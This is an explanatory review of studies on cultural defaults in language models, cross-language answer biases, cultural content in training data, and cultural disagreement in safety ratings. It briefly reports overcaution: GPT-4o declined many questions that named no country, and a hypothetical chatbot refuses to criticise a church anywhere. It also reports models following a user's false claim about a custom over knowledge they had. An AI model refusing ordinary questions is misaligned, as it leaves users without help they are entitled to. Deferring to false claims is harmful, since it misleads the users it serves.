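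The 105 food questions in *BLEnD* could also show whether food has a shared core. The researchers' criticism of the models would be much more convincing if the human table for food had a high effective rank and a high gap ratio, while a model's table for the same questions looked like the one for currency.

### Other languages and larger models

The researchers asked all their questions in English. They argue that the structure of cultural variation shouldn't depend on the language of the question. That is true of the world, but a model's answers may still vary with the language. Myung and colleagues found that models answered questions about a country better in its own language if that language is common online, and better in English if it isn't. A model's table for food might therefore look different in Spanish or Amharic. Repeating the test in several languages would show whether the model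 produces the same pattern in each.

All eight models also have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. The finding that larger models don't do better is therefore weak evidence about the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are much more capable than any in the study. Where companies hide those models' probabilities, researchers could estimate them by repeating each question and counting the answers, though asking nine questions about each of 170 countries 100 times would take 153,000 replies.

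Newer models may not make the same mistake. The recent models that Eriksson and colleagues tested made societies' views of everyday behaviour too similar, while those in the 170-country study seem to have made countries' food too different. This could be because the models differ, or because many online articles describe what makes each country's food special, while few discuss how acceptable it is to laugh at a funeral.

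## Questions that name no country: what models assume

Every question in the 170-country study names a country, but people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't say where they are. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) examines what models assume in that case, looking at their internal states as well as their answers.

They started from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes customs in different countries, and had a language model turn its profiles of 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios. In one, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. The scenario comes from the profile of Indonesia, where people usually put presents aside to open later, but the text doesn't mention Indonesia. A second version adds the sentence "This interaction takes place in Indonesia." A third also states the custom.

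Three open models wrote free-form advice, and two other models judged whether it matched the custom in the Atlas. The table shows the percentage of advice that matched.

| Model | No country | Country named | Country and custom stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 58.2 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4 | 63.2 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 51.9 | 74.5 | 95.5 |

The low scores in the first column show whose customs the models assume. They aren't errors in the usual sense, because nobody could know that the party was in Indonesia. When the question named no country, the advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

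### How far a country's name moves a model

As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as lists of thousands of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Arif and colleagues recorded the list that represents the model's state just before it starts its answer, at a layer about halfway through. They did this with and without the country's name and measured the size of the change relative to the original state. If a state had only two numbers and changed from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the change would have a length of 1 and the original state a length of 5, so the shift would be 0.2.

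In all three models, naming the United States shifted the internal state least on average, and naming the other four English-speaking countries shifted it less than naming most of the rest. A model's internal state when the prompt names no country is therefore much like its state when the prompt names the United States.

Country names that moved the model's internal state further tended to improve its advice more. The rank correlation was .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen. The pattern held without the five English-speaking countries, with correlations of .46, .40 and .59. These correlations leave most of the variation in the improvements unexplained. One reason may be that naming a country can't improve advice about customs the model never learned, however far the name moves the state.

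Each country's average comes from its own scenarios, which weakens the comparison. A scenario based on American customs may sound American even without the country's name, so adding the name would produce a smaller shift. Putting all 75 names into the same scenarios would avoid this. The prompts were also all in English, so guessing that the user lives in an English-speaking country is reasonable, though that guess doesn't help the many Indians and Nigerians who write to chatbots in English.

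*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that when the prompt gave no nationality, five open models answered questions about values much like people from a small group of mostly Western countries.

Arif and colleagues also checked whether the models' states are similar for countries with similar values. For 43 countries, they compared the distances between the models' average states with the distances between people's answers to the World Values Survey. The correlations were .34 for Llama, .28 for Gemma and .52 for Qwen, so the states roughly reflect which countries are alike. This comparison could detect a model that swaps Thailand and Brazil, which effective rank and the gap ratio can't. Even a perfect model might not reach a correlation close to 1, since the survey covers values such as religious belief and the scenarios are mostly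 about etiquette.

### Knowing a custom without using it

The sentence "This interaction takes place in Indonesia" contains no information about presents. If adding it to a prompt corrects a model's advice, the model must already have learned something about Indonesian customs that it didn't use without the sentence. A correct answer about a named country is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer when the user doesn't name one.

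The table suggests that models failing to use what they know is only part of the problem. Naming the country added 15 to 23 points, and stating the custom as well added another 21 to 34. Some of that second gain probably comes from customs the models didn't know. But when the models had to choose between two options, they picked the right one for a named country 76% to 87% of the time, so they recognise some customs they don't mention in their advice.

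*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct. The researchers tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The models usually scored at least 10 points lower when a question was in the local language but named no country than when it was in English and named the user's country. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller.

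But naming the user's country in the prompt made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped. If the user lives in Turkey, for example, a model may write standard Turkish stories instead of a more varied set.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mythology. The internal states of 18 open models clearly distinguish between traditions, but the models often name a figure from a dominant tradition when asked about others, such as Finnish or Slavic myths. These questions specify the culture, so naming it in the prompt doesn't always bring out what a model has represented.

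### Awareness of variation, or a strong default?

A large shift shows that a model treats Indonesia differently from its default assumption, but not that it had accounted for the answer varying by country before Indonesia was named.

An invented example shows why the size of the shifts can't settle this. Suppose a model's states for the United States, Indonesia and Kenya are all 1 unit apart, and its state for a question that names no country is a weighted average of the three. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, naming the United States moves the state by √((0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 2), or about 0.35. The table compares this with two other sets of weights.

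| What the model assumes if no country is named | Shift for the United States | Shift for Indonesia or Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 0 | 1 |
| 60% United States, 20% each for the others | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| An equal mix | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The real models don't fit the last row, because naming the United States changes their answers least, but they could fit either of the first two. A model in the first row only has a default, while one in the second also makes some allowance for the user being elsewhere.

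Researchers could try to test whether a model assumes the United States when a question names no country. They could add a sentence that names the United States and, separately, one that has nothing to do with culture, such as "This interaction takes place on a Tuesday." If naming the United States changes the model's internal state no more than the unrelated sentence does, the model had probably assumed the United States already.

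For now, a strong default is the simpler explanation. The imaginary model from the driving example knows the facts but assumes "right" when nobody mentions a country. It would also show a large shift for Kenya, even though its delta is zero.

### Why another study found Japan

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found a different favourite, Japan. They wrote 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life, translated them into 24 languages and put them to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each prompt ended with "Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

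In most languages, the models usually chose a country where that language is official. In English, however, the 10,560 answers mentioned Japan 2,893 times, the United States 2,028 times and India 695 times. Across all languages, excluding countries where the prompt's language is official, five models chose Japan most often and two chose the United States. For Gemini, the two countries tied for first.

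"All LLMs" is therefore an exaggeration. The preference also depends on the language. Of the study's 22 languages besides English and Japanese, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States in 11 and less often in the other 11.

The two studies can both be right because their prompts call for different things. "Choose yourself the place" calls for an example, and a model may pick Japan because it has well-known customs that illustrate the topic well. A question about what a host should do with a present doesn't draw attention to the place, so the model uses the customs it treats as normal. Similarly, an American teacher may well choose Japan for an interesting example of table manners, but assume American manners when a friend asks how to behave at dinner.

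The studies also used different models, and Arif and colleagues tested only English. A direct comparison would involve giving the same models the same questions with and without the instruction to choose a place. If the explanation is right, Japan should appear less often in the answers without the instruction, and American assumptions should appear more often.

### When the preferences appear

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text (pretraining), then usually train it on example requests and replies (supervised fine-tuning). Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared OLMo models before and after fine-tuning, using English prompts. After fine-tuning, the models mentioned both Japan and the United States much more often. The largest model named 151 countries, up from 88, but its answers were less evenly spread among them. Later training changed this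 only slightly.

This shows when the preference for Japan as an example appeared, but not when the American default in *The Culture Within* did, because Arif and colleagues didn't compare earlier versions of their models.

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a place. The questions were about facts such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. In languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the American answer, which would be correct by coincidence about 26% of the time. Models trained to follow instructions gave the American answer more often than the versions they were based on.

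However, instruction training also made the models list more answers, and a longer list is more likely to include the American one. In one example, the model was asked in Korean about an international phone code. It replied that the code depends on the location and gave those for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count the American code as an intrusion, the most common type of American bias in their results, at 17.5% of replies. But a Korean user would find the right code at the start of the list, and the reply shows more awareness of variation than "+82" alone would. The 6.5% of replies that gave American facts in place of local ones are a more serious problem.

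To show that the models prefer the United States in particular, researchers would need to check how often the lists include other foreign countries. If the models add Germany or Japan just as often, they are giving longer answers and may be no more centered on the United States than before.

### Cohere's explanation: less culture in later training

Cohere, which develops multilingual models, blames the training data. Its article *The Culture Funnel* (2026) says too many people assume that models already have enough cultural knowledge and only need the right prompt. The article summarises Cohere's own research paper of the same name, in which Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a Cohere model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data. Most of the data came from other organisations' public datasets, so the results may not apply to data that companies keep private.

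The model labelled 65% of the pretraining documents and 12% of the supervised fine-tuning requests as cultural. The share was 18% for alignment data, which teaches models which replies to prefer, and 0.8% for reasoning data. Cohere calls this a funnel, and Sahu and colleagues write that the share falls at each stage, but in their own figures it rises between fine-tuning and alignment.

Much of the drop occurs because later training concentrates on maths, which makes up 42% of the fine-tuning data and 89% of the reasoning data. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it went from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning and 36% in alignment.

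However, the real drop is probably smaller than the measured one from 65% to 12%. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the user's side of the later data, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. They also took similar numbers of documents from most languages, which gives small languages more weight than in ordinary training. People and the labelling model often disagreed about what counts as cultural, with agreement between 0.11 and 0.61 depending on the language, where 1 is perfect.

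How often a country is mentioned doesn't explain the preference for Japan either. Sahu and colleagues labelled fine-tuning data from the developers of OLMo 3, one of the model families whose preference for Japan and the United States grew after fine-tuning, but India appears most often in the cultural requests in that data. The example replies might mention Japan more often, but Sahu and colleagues didn't label them. Labelling them would be a simple way to check.

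Sahu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model on data labelled by culture, place, language, subject and type of task. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the model's score by 8 points on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge behaviour by a given country's norms, and lowered it by 1 point on the everyday facts in *BLEnD*. Cohere's article reports the gain but not the fall.

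The labels seem to have helped the model apply cultural information without teaching it more facts, which supports the distinction between knowing cultural facts and applying them. But the labels also covered subjects and tasks, so the improvement may not come from the cultural labels. The experiment also weakens Cohere's objection to relying on prompts, because the amount of cultural content in the data stayed the same.

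### One answer, several answers or a question

In an example from Mor-Lan and colleagues, a user asks in Spanish for the emergency phone number and the model answers "911". That number works in Mexico and the United States, but the number in Spain is 112.

| Reply | Example | What the model has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One default answer | "911." | The number in one country |
| A spread of answers | "911 in Mexico, 112 in Spain." | The main numbers and where they apply |
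| A question back | "Which country are you in?" | That the number depends on the country |

A default answer is best if nearly everyone who asks would need the same one, or if a mistake does little harm. Models already favour larger countries when several share a language, according to Mor-Lan and colleagues. This makes the default right for more people, but the wrong answers always go to the same people, such as Hondurans and Bolivians.

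Whether a chatbot should ask before answering depends on how often its default answer is wrong and how much that matters. Suppose a wrong answer is 20 times as bad for the user as having to answer a question. If the default is right for 90% of users, the expected harm of using it is 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the harm of asking, so the chatbot should ask. If it is right for 99%, the expected harm is 0.2, so the chatbot should answer directly. A rough sense of how much answers vary helps with this decision.

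Listing each country's answer works well when there are only a few answers and the user can easily tell which one applies. If someone asks how to call an ambulance, the chatbot can give the numbers for both Mexico and Spain, because the user will know which country they are in and shouldn't have to answer a question first. A list is less useful for tax deadlines, because there are too many countries, or for a wedding speech, because the chatbot can't write a different one for each.

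When a question names no country, it is better for a chatbot to ask which one the user means, but always asking is annoying, especially if the language or an earlier message makes the country obvious. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that named no country, it declined to answer 64% of those about cities and 32% of those about names, which their test counted as failures. With a real user, "Where do you live?" would often have been a sensible reply, but a plain refusal would not.

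The chatbot also has to ask the right question. In Arif and colleagues' scenarios, stating only the country led to suitable advice 58% to 75% of the time, stating only the custom 76% to 82%, and stating both 93% to 96%. The judges marked the advice against the same custom, so it isn't surprising that stating it helped. Still, a chatbot that asks only for the country may miss the more useful information. For the birthday present, it could ask, "Where is the party, and do people there usually open presents straight away?"

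However, when the prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its real custom, as a mistaken user might, the share of suitable advice fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen. The models often followed the false claim even when they had given the right advice from the country's name alone.

The models' advice depended heavily on how the prompt presented the claim. In a smaller sample, Qwen gave suitable advice 48% of the time when the false claim was stated plainly, 5% when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and 91% when the user added that they weren't sure. The other two models followed the same pattern. Users may therefore get better advice if they say they are guessing, and a chatbot that looks up a custom on an unreliable website could do worse than one that relies on its training.

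## Safety ratings: picking out the items on which cultures disagree

Developers also have to decide which replies a chatbot shouldn't give. They usually ask people to rate whether texts, images or conversations are safe, and train models on the ratings. If most raters come from a few countries, a model may learn only what people there consider harmful.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidates for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and demographics such as age and gender, and found only eight. They used these eight to test whether a rater's culture affects safety ratings, how often cultures disagree about a particular item, and whether language models can predict the disagreement.

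### Cultural zones

Saakyan and colleagues grouped the raters using a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places countries according to their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in political decisions. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

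The map divides countries into zones, including English-speaking, Confucian, African-Islamic and Latin American ones. The zones reflect values and history more than location, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. A zone isn't a permanent description of a country, because according to the World Values Survey, later generations move towards secular and self-expression values as populations become richer and better educated.

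The two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the survey, but that figure doesn't include differences among people in the same country.

### Splitting variation into two parts

Suppose four people in each of two zones rate how harmful a post is, from 0 to 4. In zone A they answer 0, 0, 2 and 2, and in zone B they answer 1, 1, 3 and 3. The zone averages are 1 and 2, and the overall average is 1.5.

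Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For all eight ratings it is 1.25. Each zone's average is 0.5 away from the overall average, so the variance between zones is 0.5² = 0.25. Each person's rating is 1 away from their zone's average, so the variance within zones is 1² = 1. These add up to 1.25, so 20% of the variance is between zones and 80% is within them.

Real datasets are messier because people rate different items, and some items are worse than others. A multilevel model handles this by estimating several sources of variation at once:

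rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + remainder

Saakyan and colleagues added demographics to this model, then the rater's zone. If zone matters beyond demographics, adding it should improve the model's fit and reduce the unexplained difference in strictness between raters. The last column gives the size of that reduction.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Reduction from adding zone |
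|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% |
| D3 | Offensiveness of texts | 4,309 | 4.8% |
| Severity | How upsetting 66 kinds of harmful content are | 1,416 | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of texts | 1,039 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of the raters' own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) |
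| DIVE | Harmfulness of AI-generated images | 636 | None |

Zone significantly improved the fit in the first six datasets. The average reduction across all eight was 4.6%.

The largest effect, in CulturalFrames, is also one of the least reliable, because raters from each culture saw their own set of images and a difference between zones could come from the images rather than the people. PRISM has a similar problem, since people in different places may start different conversations. In DIVE, zone improved the fit, but no longer did once the researchers added demographics. All the DIVE raters lived in Britain or the United States, where ethnicity may carry much of the same information as country of birth.

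These percentages refer only to differences in strictness, which are a small part of the total variation. In D3, strictness accounts for about 22% of the variation in ratings, and zone explains about 5% of that, or about 1% of the total.

But strictness is an average over many items. If one zone objects to mocking religion and another to insulting gay people, both may be equally strict on average, and this model wouldn't show that they disagree. Researchers have to look at individual items to find the disagreement.

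### Items that only one group considers unsafe

For this, Saakyan and colleagues used four larger groups, the quadrants formed by the map's two axes. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would consider it unsafe. Without raters from that quadrant, the item would be labeled "safe".

They required at least three raters per quadrant, and tried to exclude quadrants whose raters were all of the same gender, age group or ethnicity. From the votes, they estimated *H*, the probability that most people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe. For quadrant *q*, the sensitivity score is

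*S* = *H*(*q*) × [1 − *H*(second quadrant)] × [1 − *H*(third quadrant)] × …

with one factor for each of the other quadrants that have enough raters. An item counts as sensitive if *S* is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

One post in D3 calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how long it will take to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant considered it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. *H* is about 0.98 for the first group and 0.002 for the second, so *S* is about 0.98.

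The share of sensitive items was 13.9% in DIVE, 13.1% in DICES-990, 11.1% in CREHate, 10.9% in D3 and 3.0% in Severity. NLPositionality had only nine usable items. Saakyan and colleagues left out PRISM and CulturalFrames, in which raters from different cultures didn't judge the same items.

The average of about 10% depends heavily on the cut-off for *S*. It falls to 3.4% with a cut-off of 0.7 and to 0.4% with a cut-off of 0.9.

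Chance could also account for some of the sensitive items. Suppose two groups of three raters have identical views, and each person is equally likely to call an item safe or unsafe. The method would still classify about 22% of items as culturally sensitive. The real datasets usually have more raters per item, and people agree about many items, so the 22% isn't an estimate of the error in the 10%. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants and counting again would show how many sensitive items to expect by chance.

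The number of items a company would mislabel also depends on which group of raters it leaves out. DICES-990 had raters in the United States and India, and of its 130 sensitive conversations, 107 were unsafe only according to the Indian raters and 23 only according to the American ones. In D3, leaving out the traditional, survival-focused quadrant would affect 289 items, compared with 12 for the secular, survival-focused quadrant.

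These items are mislabelled only if a company should treat anything one quadrant objects to as unsafe, and for some items it should not. A chatbot that refused to criticise the Catholic Church anywhere because some people find such criticism offensive would be less useful to everyone else. Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship, and mention adapting models to particular places as an alternative.

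### Models as substitute raters

Hiring raters from every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could replace them. They trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B, on human ratings. They also gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of each quadrant's values and asked them to answer as a rater from that quadrant would. The data came from DICES-990, CREHate and D3.

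The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. A program that labels every item unsafe has perfect recall, so it can have a fairly high F1 without distinguishing between items. On the D3 test items, it would score 0.53 for the secular, survival-focused quadrant and 0.68 for the traditional, self-expressive one. None of the four models clearly beat it for either quadrant. They beat it on DICES-990 and CREHate, but neither dataset has ratings from all four quadrants.

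Saakyan and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't replace human raters. That is sensible for the models they tested, but Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano are small and ran with little reasoning effort, so larger models might do better. A model's ratings can also be informative about a quadrant even if its F1 is lower than that of the "always unsafe" program, because F1 gives no credit for correctly recognising safe items.

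### Models that flag disagreement

Saakyan and colleagues also used models to pick out items that people from different cultures should check. They trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish the 485 sensitive items in D3 from 485 that all quadrants considered safe. Labelling everything sensitive would give an F1 of 0.67. Gemma scored 0.72, a statistically significant improvement (p = .044), and DeBERTa scored 0.71, which wasn't quite significant (p = .071).

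This is close to a direct test of variational awareness. To flag the post about the Catholic Church, a model only has to predict that people would disagree about it, not which quadrant would object, whereas a model used as a substitute rater has to predict each quadrant's verdict correctly.

The improvement is small but could still save work. For example, a model with an F1 of 0.72 might flag 75% of the sensitive items and a third of the safe ones. If 100 of 1,000 items were sensitive, it would flag 375 items, including 75 sensitive ones. A random selection of 375 would include about 38 sensitive items. Companies would need to collect new ratings first, though, because models trained on D3 didn't reliably find sensitive items in CREHate or DICES-990.

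It is less clear whether the models learned to recognise cultural disagreement. Every quadrant considered all the other test items safe, so a model could do well by flagging anything mildly offensive. The models trained to find sensitive items were also better than chance at finding items that every quadrant considered unsafe. Saakyan and colleagues suggest that sensitive items teach models a richer idea of what is unsafe, but a model that only looked for signs of harm would produce the same result.

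A harder test would mix the sensitive items with items that divide people within every quadrant. Both kinds are controversial, but only the sensitive items divide people along cultural lines. To tell them apart, a model would need some ability to distinguish disagreement between cultures from disagreement within them.

DeBERTa and Gemma seem to have predicted disagreement better than they predicted verdicts, as you would expect if these were separate abilities. But the two tests used different items and baselines. A fairer comparison would use each model's predicted verdicts on the flagging test's items to work out where cultures disagree, then check whether those predictions were less accurate than the model's flags.

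### Most variation is within countries

The strongest reason for caution about cultural differences is that people in the same country disagree so much. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies of work-related values, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. They found that 79% to 84% of the variation was within countries rather than between them. Occupation, divided into just seven categories, explained about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power.

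Even these figures probably overstate how much country matters, because Taras and colleagues analysed group averages, which hide differences between individuals. They note that Geert Hofstede, who developed the framework these studies use, had found that country explained only 4.2% of the variation in people's answers.

In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz analysed three large surveys and found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Schwartz responded in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (2014) by separating culture from personal values. On this view, a society's culture is a system of norms behind its institutions, and people can live under the same norms without sharing the same values. This matters for safety ratings, which often record personal reactions. The DIVE ratings that Saakyan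 and colleagues used, for example, record how harmful each rater finds an image, and the rater may know that most people around them would disagree.

A model that learns only the differences between cultures may therefore stereotype people. In D3, raters from the African-Islamic zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average than those from the English-speaking zone. But strictness varied within zones too, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. If strictness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen rater from the English-speaking zone would be stricter than one from the African-Islamic zone about 37% of the time. A chatbot that withheld a joke from users in Cairo but told it to users in Toronto would often misjudge people in both cities.

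Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their data to stereotype individuals. They also point out that a quadrant can combine countries with quite different values.

However, a small average difference can change the decision about an item. Suppose 45% of people in one zone and 55% in another consider a post unsafe. With equal numbers of people from each, zone explains only 1% of the variation in their votes, about the same share as in D3. Yet a company that follows the majority in each zone would label the post safe in the first and unsafe in the second, overruling 45% of the people in each.

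Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) found in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* that religion and sexuality were among the areas of life in which countries differ most. Posts about these subjects may be worth showing to raters from several cultures, even if a rater's cultural zone hardly affects the average rating.

Flagging such posts carries less risk of stereotyping than predicting how each culture would rate them, because people still make the judgement. The raters from each country should also vary, for example in age and occupation. Five students from Cairo may agree that a post is harmless even if most of the city's older residents would disagree.
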